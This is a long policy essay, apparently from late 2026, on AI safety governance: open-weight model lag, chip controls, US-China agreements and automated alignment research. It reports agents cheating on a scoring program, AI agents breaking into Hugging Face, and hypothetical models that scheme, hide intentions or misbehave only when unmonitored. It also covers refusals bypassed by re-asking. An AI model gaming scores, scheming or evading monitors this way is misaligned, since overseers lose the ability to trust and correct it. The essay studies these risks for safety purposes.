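Other Chinese developers have done less, at least in the models that outsiders have tested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, mostly those involving reverse engineering, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports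 that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks for government evaluators.

These results don't prove that the developers are indifferent to safety. A developer that publishes weights knows that anyone can train the refusals away, so it may reasonably see little point in them. It could put more effort into filtering the training data, as Moonshot did, but that is the kind of safeguard most likely to make a model worse at programming.

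Some Western developers have similar reasons. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites the French company Mistral, which released some models without safeguards to "empower users to test and refine moderation". The paper also lists wider benefits of openness, such as more innovation, more outside scrutiny and less concentration of power. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere raised concentration of power as an objection to Amodei's slowdown plan, saying that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the limits for everyone (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). People who hold this view care about risk, and they count control by a few companies as one of the risks.

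Meta seems to come closest to trusting the market to supply enough safety. Mark Zuckerberg's argument that consumers won't buy a dangerous product works fairly well when the model itself misbehaves, but badly when a customer wants to use it to hurt somebody else. xAI is harder to place. Elon Musk supported slowing down and the company signed the White House accord, but outsiders can't tell from either how well xAI filters or monitors its models.

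Overall, the companies' conduct fits the pattern in the table, with Moonshot as a partial exception. Moonshot's case is encouraging because it shows that an open-release firm will give up some capability in order to reduce misuse. But the concession was small, and Moonshot made it when its government was about to restrict similar technology, so it may not have been entirely voluntary.

### How far behind open-weight models are

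The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months overall. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November.

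Hacking ability spreads more slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier as of 16 October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, released in June, and six to ten months for most of 2025. The two sources used different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap has widened since the summer.

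Open models can be only months behind closed models overall and still lack a particular ability completely. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The best closed models in the comparison, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But K3's successor more than doubled its score on Moonshot's test within a few months, so open models may soon gain abilities they now lack.

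The estimates also depend on whether the benchmark questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and estimated the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A developer can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident. When K3 came out, thezvi suspected in *On Kimi K3* that it did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

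The lag is longer still for someone with few computers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a September study by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla estimated the overall gap at 4.4 months, but noted that K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and listed a setup of 64 or more specialised chips for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. A small group can still rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model. The host can ban a user, which restores some control, but the user can move to another host.

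Mozilla also found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year. That projection is too uncertain to plan on, because both rates are fitted to a small number of models and closed developers have recently accelerated.

### What the lag does to safeguards on closed models

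A filter on a closed model stops someone from using that model to attack a power company. Once an open model is equally good, the attacker can download it and remove any safeguards it has. Even a perfect filter therefore delays this kind of misuse only by about as long as open models lag behind closed ones. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, though its value depends on how they use it.

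Suppose a new closed model can find a certain set of weaknesses, and defenders with access to it fix 15% of those remaining each month. After *m* months, the share still open is 0.85^*m*. The last column of this table assumes programmers also introduce new weaknesses each month, equal to 5% of the original number.

| Lag before an equal open model appears | Weaknesses left | Weaknesses left if new ones keep appearing |
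|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% | 74% |
| 6 months | 38% | 58% |
| 9 months | 23% | 49% |

If the lag shrank from six months to three, defenders would have to fix about 28% of the remaining weaknesses each month, instead of 15%, to be equally well prepared. If new weaknesses keep appearing at a steady rate, the share left unfixed never falls below a third, however long the lag.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much damage the filter prevents. If damage from attacks is proportional to the weaknesses left, and no new ones appear, a perfect filter with a six-month lag prevents 62% of the damage the new ability would otherwise cause, and one with a three-month lag prevents 39%. If defenders fix nothing, the damage starts later and then continues at the full rate. So a developer that filters its model but gives defenders no early access loses much of the filter's potential benefit.

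Real defenders also have to deliver each repair before an attacker can exploit it, because a published repair shows where the weakness is. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes for Firefox that programmers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The example should therefore count a weakness as fixed only when users have installed the update, and the 15% may be optimistic for organisations that install updates slowly.

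The newest closed models can do things that no open model can do yet, and each month that this remains true helps defenders. Some people nonetheless conclude that restricting closed models is pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agreed in June with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that nobody could any longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. That is right about abilities that open models already have, but thezvi objects to treating the availability of weaker models as a reason to remove safeguards from stronger ones.

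A filter on dangerous biology would achieve much less if an equally capable open model were released six months later, because extra time to prepare does little to help defenders against a new pathogen.

### What attackers do with open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers run "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents to probe a target. Security professionals built these to test their clients' defences. The NCSC attributed the spread largely to attackers combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission.

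Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found such frameworks on 8,105 internet hosts. Some of those hosts probably belong to legitimate testers.

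Price helps explain the appeal. In AISI's tests on a simulated company network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. Opus gets further on each attempt, but an attacker looking for any badly protected organisation may prefer to make more attempts.

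The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers found passwords left in the open, wrongly configured servers and unprotected connections between programs. They did it faster and more persistently than people could. These findings are limited evidence about filters on frontier models, because attacks that need only an old weakness and a mediocre model would happen even if every closed developer had perfect filters. The mention of resellers does support stricter account checks, since some of the attackers are using closed models.

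The attacks so far are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later frameworks may be stealthier. Its finding that attackers exploit nothing new also reflects the models available in autumn 2026, and GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks suggest that it will not stay true.

### Which levers reach which developers

The ratings in this table are rough judgements about measures that governments and other developers could take.

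| Lever | Indifferent firm | Firm that thinks the risk is small | Open-release firm | State seeking advantage | Group that wants to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper safeguards | Some effect | Strong | Some, if they stay in the weights | Some, for use at home | None |
| Liability | Strong, up to what the firm is worth | Moderate | Weak | None | None |
| Denial of chips | Slows Chinese firms | Slows Chinese firms | Slows Chinese firms | Slows China | Almost none |
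| Threats between states | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Moderate | Weak |
| Agreement with China | Indirect | Indirect | Moderate | Moderate | Indirect |
| Hardening society | Works regardless | Works regardless | Works regardless | Works in part | Works in part |

#### Cheaper safeguards and liability

Cheaper safeguards are most likely to win over firms that underestimate the danger. Anthropic's newest classifiers add 3.5% as much computing cost as the older design did. If the older design was barely worth its cost to a firm that estimated the risk accurately, the new one is worth it even to a firm whose estimate is 28 times too low. This calculation leaves out the cost of annoying customers by wrongly blocking their requests, which may exceed the computing cost. A firm that doesn't care about the danger at all will still need another reason to adopt the safeguard, such as a contract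 that requires it.

When a firm releases its model openly, only safeguards that remain in the weights still work. Filtering the training data costs little and Moonshot was willing to do it, so research that makes such filtering more precise could change what open developers do, though it wouldn't help with a group that wants to cause harm.

Liability can influence a firm that is indifferent to safety by making it pay for more of the damage it causes, but a firm that thinks the risk is small will expect never to pay. Liability is also less effective when a model is released openly, because one person may alter the model and another may use it, and a court would struggle to decide how much blame belongs to the company that published it. Domestic laws also have little effect on a developer that does no business in the country that passed them, and none on a foreign state.

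#### Chips

A government can deny a developer chips without the developer's cooperation. The US already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. The US Commerce Department's export control office says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

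The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, anywhere in the world. The rule can also cover chips installed earlier if the data centre starts serving such a customer. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for companies based in the US.

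According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. That many chips is small by frontier standards but enough to run about eleven copies of Kimi K3 in the 64-chip arrangement that Mozilla lists, so the rule mainly hinders training and does little to stop people from using existing models. A company might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, though this would suit some kinds of work better than others.

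The reported effects are mostly predictions so far. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months if closed developers also keep blocking distillation. In the worked example, increasing the lag from six months to nine would reduce the share of weaknesses left open from 38% to 23%, provided that defenders keep working.

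Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a model starts three months behind and its successor comes six months later, the lag averages six months. If the successor takes a year, the lag averages nine. However, another developer can release a model in the meantime, and some open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo, do not depend on Chinese access to chips.

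The rule is a flawed way to improve safety practice because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how it behaves. Moonshot gets no extra chips for removing hacking data, and an American company can leave such data in without losing any. The rule also gives Chinese developers a reason to stop depending on American technology, and DeepSeek is already moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Denying them chips may therefore work well for only a few years, which would be acceptable if the dangerous part of the takeoff is over by then.

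Chip controls do almost nothing to stop a small group that wants to do harm, because such a group downloads a frontier model or steals access to one instead of training its own.

#### Threats between states

A state that doesn't care about harm to others may still care about retaliation. Suppose it would gain 10 from an AI-assisted attack and lose 30 from retaliation. The threat of retaliation deters the attack only if the victim would identify the attacker and respond more than a third of the time. Open models make the attacker harder to identify, because anyone could have used them and the attack reveals little about who did. A state can also pass off its attack as the work of criminals who use the same framework.

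States could in principle also threaten each other over development, for example by warning that they will sabotage a project that looks close to superintelligence. This requires both sides to be able to tell when a project has crossed the line. Companies can't currently tell what their rivals do with unreleased models, and foreign governments are even less able to. A state that thinks a threat is likely to be carried out also has a reason to hide its project and hurry. Threats between states can indirectly restrain private firms, since a government that fears retaliation has a motive to control the companies on its territory. They are less likely to deter a group with no territory, which has much less to lose.

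#### Agreement with China

Amodei's plan ends with an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next come tests before release, perhaps through an international standards body, and then a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. The hardest is a general slowdown or pause. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

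The first public reactions were negative. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to restrain China "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". At that point, both governments sounded like the state in the table that wants an advantage.

China's suspicion has a basis. Amodei wants the US to seek coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and a speed limit that applies equally to both sides preserves any existing lead. If the US is nine months ahead and both sides move at half speed, the same gap takes 18 months to close. China would give up its chance to catch up and get only lower risk in return. It might want access to chips as part of the deal, which Amodei would refuse.

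The easier agreements don't have this problem. Neither government gains if a terrorist group gets help with a pathogen, and China's draft export controls show that it already sees some hacking tools as a danger to itself. A shared rule requiring developers to test models for such abilities before publishing their weights would cover Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which no American law does. It would be easier to accept because it would not affect the two governments' own use of AI.

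The only concrete measure so far is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China in September. Its purpose is limited but sensible. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But a developer has to know what its agents are doing before anyone can use the hotline, and OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise an alert.

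#### Hardening society

The remaining lever works on the victims instead of the developers. Bernardi and colleagues call it adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI abilities while taking it as given that those abilities exist and spread. They compare it with adapting to climate change by building sea walls, as opposed to cutting emissions. Society can intervene at three stages, which they illustrate with criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets:

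1. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its staff's contact details, and the police can make punishment more likely.
2. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, and let very few of them open the most sensitive files.
3. Remedy reduces the damage after a success. The company can keep false documents among the real ones so that a thief doesn't know which to trust.

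The total harm is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. Halving each of these cuts the harm by seven-eighths and doesn't require persuading developers of anything.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that pace, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. Far more organisations could then afford it than any agreement could cover. Adaptation also reduces the need for broad filters, which block students and doctors along with criminals.

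The NCSC's advice for resisting the new attacks is an example of this kind of adaptation. It advises organisations to find out which of their systems are visible from the internet, close off those that needn't be, and fix the rest. It also recommends limiting how fast anyone can send requests or open accounts, and planting bait such as fake passwords that no honest user would touch. Most of these measures protect against an attack regardless of who built the model behind it. A patient state that has found weaknesses it hasn't disclosed will still get into some systems, so defenders of the most important ones also need backups and a way to keep working after a break-in.

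Hardening defences is slow, and many people have to pay for it. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. The organisations that neglect basic security today are also the least likely to change quickly. To defend against biological weapons, society could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and speed up vaccine production, but these measures take years to put in place. If the first open model that can help with a pathogen comes a few months after the first closed one, governments have to start on these measures before either model exists.

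## When interim safeguards stop being enough, and what the time is for

Filters, monitors, permissions and hardened defences each work only up to some level of AI ability, and nobody knows in advance what that level is. So developers and governments have to watch for signs that AI is approaching it. Before AI reaches it, they need either better alignment methods or a way to keep AI below it.

### Signs that safeguards are running out

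Tests are often the first safeguard to stop being useful, because every new model passes them. AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that after two OpenAI models beat it, AISI said "it was solved the first time we used it". If an ability doubles every five months, testers who need five months to build a test must aim for twice what models can do when they start, or the test will be too easy when they finish. For the test to stay useful for another five months, they must aim for four times that level. A test that every model passes still proves that the ability exists, but it doesn't show how much further the ability goes.

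The argument that a model can't do harm is also getting weaker. OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached at least the High level in all three and Critical in hacking. thezvi doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't sure. As this argument weakens, developers depend more on monitoring. For now, monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But thezvi expects that monitoring the reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most.

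Another bad sign is AI producing most of the evidence that AI is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could take over this work gradually. At first, people decide what to measure and how far to trust the results, while AI agents run the experiments. Later, the agents invent the measures and assemble the safety case, and people review the work as a funding body does, by reading reports from its grant holders. A developer could check how far this has gone by asking staff to rebuild the safety case's main argument without help from a model.

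Monitoring doesn't help if the harm becomes permanent before anyone notices. OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over Zero Energy, so in eight days it could take over a dozen such networks one after another. Engineers can rebuild a network, but they can't delete copies of a model's weights on computers they don't know about, and they may never find out that a model tampered with its successor's training.

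By the end of 2026, the first two signs had clearly appeared in hacking. AI was also collecting and reviewing much of the safety evidence, though people still made the final judgement. No known break-in by a misbehaving model had done large and lasting damage, so developers could still learn from their mistakes.

### What a developer can do at that point

A developer that sees these signs can hold its models at their present level, slow down, stop, or carry on and rely on AI to align the next model. Holding means continuing to sell and use its current models but training nothing more capable. This keeps its existing safety evidence relevant for a while, although better software around a model can still make it more dangerous.

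A developer that is ahead can slow down without losing its place. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". The slowdown can last only as long as the lead, which may be very short if everyone is racing. Anthropic's delay to its next model is a small example. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, no security incident prompted the delay, and the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over a hundred more, and that it now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. The delay is a slowdown rather than a hold, because small-scale research on new models continues.

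Stopping altogether, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race, means accepting that others will move ahead. A developer might do it because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will, or because it wants to ease the competitive pressure on its rivals. It could still publish safety research for everyone. But the companies still racing would pose the same danger, and the developer that dropped out would gradually lose access to the most capable models, which most need studying. Amodei considers a general halt impractical and undesirable.

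That leaves the plan most developers favour, which is to have AI do the alignment research.

### Letting AI align its successor

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain. Agent *N* and human researchers study how to align Agent *N* + 1, then estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, Agent *N* + 1 is deployed and helps to assess Agent *N* + 2. People have to establish by other means that the first agent isn't scheming.

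A gradual takeoff makes each handover easier but requires more of them. If each handover has an independent 5% chance of an undetected failure, the chance of at least one failure across ten handovers is 40%. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of handovers, so it lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk of each handover by more than half.

The best evidence for the plan is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and for each one a small open model of two to seven billion parameters that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for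 about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's work.

The score combined three to five benchmarks and rewarded balanced progress. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues took the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score and calculated the share of it that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

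The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced most of the failures in longer simulated conversations. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

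The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues point out. Each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search through many possible fixes quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people do.

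In a second experiment, which was closer to the chain, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it had been optimising for that same audit, so the score is less convincing than one from a test it had never seen. The audit also does not show whether the improvement would survive long further training on other tasks.

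A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these cases. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued reward harder might tamper with the scoring itself.

### Research that nobody can score

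All of this relied on benchmarks the agents could use to check whether a fix had worked. Much of alignment research has no such measure, so someone has to judge which questions matter and what a result means for a model that doesn't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that judgement by asking models which of two safety research proposals was better.

Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another human researcher would agree on which proposal was better 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about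 as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

Small differences in judgement compound when someone has to choose among many ideas. If eight proposals compete in a knockout and the judge picks the better of each pair 60% of the time, the best proposal wins all three rounds 22% of the time (0.6³). That rises to 46% if the judge is right 77% of the time, and falls to 12.5% if the judge tosses a coin. Chen and colleagues' agents could avoid this problem by trying every idea and keeping whichever scored highest.

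*TASTE* also has weaknesses. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the labels partly reflect the discussion and the selection. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If these belong to the same 92 pairs, it got only about four of the remaining 18 right, fewer than guessing would give. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, which developers might be able to correct.

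In November, Mowshowitz reported that after *TASTE* was changed to remove a shortcut, newer models scored lower than older ones, and some scored below chance. Random guessing should score 50%. If a model reliably scores 40%, its answers differ systematically from the experts', and the opposite answers would match the experts' 60% of the time. Mowshowitz suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research. They could even be right, but finding out would require an independent measure, which this work lacks.

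Bowkis and colleagues argue that this makes automated alignment dangerous even if no model is scheming. Their concern is with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training on human approval then hides errors. Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 errors and reviewers can spot 90. Training could remove those 90 and leave the other ten, so the work would look flawless to the reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model work out that it is being tested for scheming.

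Studies that are each correct on their own terms can also add up to a bad conclusion. Suppose people give a new model a 20% chance of scheming, and an agent then produces ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 2%, more than 80 times as high. People also treat related studies as independent, but agents that share weights and training data are more likely to share assumptions, and they write far more papers than anyone can compare.

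In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and they gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. But a mistaken safety case might lead a company to release a model that nobody could stop. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares this with the autopilots of the 1980s and 1990s, which sometimes flew aircraft into the ground while meeting their specifications exactly. It took outside specialists in human behaviour to see that meeting the specification was the wrong test of safety.

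The best reply is that AI can help make the unmeasurable parts measurable. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using agents that are good at experiments to test and improve the methods people use to check harder research. In one such method, two AI systems debate a claim so that a person has to judge only the point they disagree on. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this method on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, to see whether it leads non-experts to the experts' answers. Agents could run thousands of such trials. The trials wouldn't show whether a method that helps ordinary people judge experts also helps experts judge a superintelligence. Existing methods also don't deal well with shared assumptions.

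Researchers can also turn newly discovered failures into benchmarks, and agents are then likely to make fast progress on them. Chen and colleagues hope to train models to predict which failures will appear in the next generation. But they expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix will take days instead of half an hour.

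### Whether methods carry over to a model that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that no amount of this work on weaker models would be enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone if it tried and the time after. Researchers have to develop and test their methods in the first period, and those methods then have to work in the second, when conditions differ in at least one important way because an attempt could now succeed. The methods also have to work the first time, because nobody would be left to fix them if they failed.

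In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, the writer Holden Karnofsky distinguishes two difficulties. One is that weak systems may lack the behaviour that researchers need to study, as if doctors could experiment only on mice. The other is that an AI may behave well only while people are in control. Karnofsky compares the people testing it to King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each daughter while he still held the throne. The first difficulty has become less serious because the models of 2026 deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study this behaviour. The second remains because nobody can safely give a model a real chance to take over.

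Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can reply that the first model able to take over will be only slightly more capable than the one before it, which researchers will have studied closely, and that researchers can also stage fake opportunities to misbehave and see what the model does. This reply is reasonable if motives change as gradually as abilities, but a model's behaviour can change suddenly even when its abilities do not. In the same way, an employee who would steal only if sure of not being caught will behave well until the security camera breaks. Staged opportunities are meant to catch this, but they work less well as models get better at recognising tests.

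The disagreement is partly about whether the important change is in what a model can do or in what it believes it can get away with. If researchers could read a model's beliefs and aims directly, they could settle much of the disagreement before the dangerous point. They can't yet do so reliably, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers won't be able to in time.

Karnofsky worries most that fixes for early problems will hide later ones. In his scenario, companies train their models not to insult customers or give false information, and complaints fall. Later models fake research data or steal money, and companies respond in the same way, by punishing what they catch. The incidents become rarer, and managers extrapolate from the trend that a large enough model will cause none.

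The same drop in recorded incidents can have two explanations. Suppose an AI steals 100 times a year and people catch it 50 times. If training makes it steal only ten times and people still catch half, they record five thefts. If training instead teaches it to steal only when the chance of being caught is one in ten, it can steal 50 times and they again record five. Recorded thefts fall by 90% either way, but in the second case the AI has also learned to wait until it is unlikely to be caught.

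To tell these cases apart, a developer needs evidence it did not use in training, like the benchmark Chen and colleagues kept from their agents. It can also read a model's reasoning, and Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often state their bad intentions openly. This is good evidence that Karnofsky's scenario hasn't fully come true, and a good reason not to punish models for what they write in their reasoning, since that could teach them to stop writing it down.

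### How much time would be enough

If the research needs longer than the takeoff allows, someone has to slow the takeoff, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. He argues that critics often avoid the central question of whether to slow down when humanity can't survive otherwise. In his view, anyone who accepts that some realistic cases are like this, but still opposes slowing down, is in effect planning to die in those cases. He mainly wants people to start now on building the ability to slow down, so that they can use it if the evidence gets worse.

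Carlsmith also thinks that the incentives may be better than people assume, and gives an example with two countries. If one country rushes to superintelligence alone, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and if it survives it shapes the world that follows. If both go slowly, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the resulting world is a compromise. Count the first country's preferred world as 1, its rival's as *r*, extinction as 0, and the compromise as halfway between the two worlds. Then going slowly is better for the first country, provided that its rival also does so, if

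0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2 > 0.5

which means that *r* must be above one ninth. Even a country that strongly dislikes its rival might accept that. But a country that thinks the risk is 10% if it rushes and 2% if both go slowly needs *r* to be above 0.84. Whether restraint appeals to a government therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it believes AI to be, and a government that sees no danger will rush whatever its rival does.

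Carlsmith takes the objections to restraint seriously. International restraint could put a few governments in control of AI, or give an advantage to authoritarian states that cheat. A badly designed slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. A complete ban would stop the alignment research that the extra time is meant for, because that research needs capable models. Carlsmith still supports restraint, but for these reasons rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for restraint full-time.

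Amodei wants a smaller slowdown, enough to gain a year or two to study today's models, and calls them an "almost endless gold mine" of information about what goes wrong. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses for the time: training and monitoring models more carefully, improving alignment, learning to interpret what happens inside models, and building better tests.

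How much a year helps depends on what limits this work. Anthropic spends about 6% of its research computing on safety. If computing power were the only limit, doubling that share would achieve as much as doubling the time, and it would slow capability research by only about 6%. A company that asks for more time should therefore be able to explain why it hasn't already doubled its share. One good answer is that more chips don't speed up some of the work, such as watching how agents behave over weeks or waiting for outside evaluators to finish. Automated researchers also help least with this kind of work.

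thezvi objects that Amodei's position works only if careful management and a moderate amount of caution can make the risk acceptably small. That is roughly true of present models, as thezvi accepts, and most of the summer's break-ins would not have happened at better-run companies. It would not be true of a superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and in that case two years of better management would mostly produce a well-run failure. Amodei's best defence is that a slowdown of a year or two is achievable and would show whether the problem is tractable, after which people could ask for more.

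The AI Futures Project asks for much more. Axios' *First look* describes its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified deal between the US and China, so that the last stretch takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and publish everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. A decade would leave time to try again when ideas fail, and to carry out measures that governments can't complete in two years.

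The plan would become harder to enforce as the technology spreads. If a dollar continues to buy 1.5 times as much computing each year, it will buy almost 200 times as much in 2040 as in 2027, so far more groups could afford to break the agreement. Publishing research methods would help them. Inspectors would need to control chips ever more tightly, which would concentrate the power that the plan is meant to spread. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, accepts that governments will probably not listen but thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good. Even if the agreement lasted only five years, it would give researchers more time than any other proposal that a developer might realistically support.

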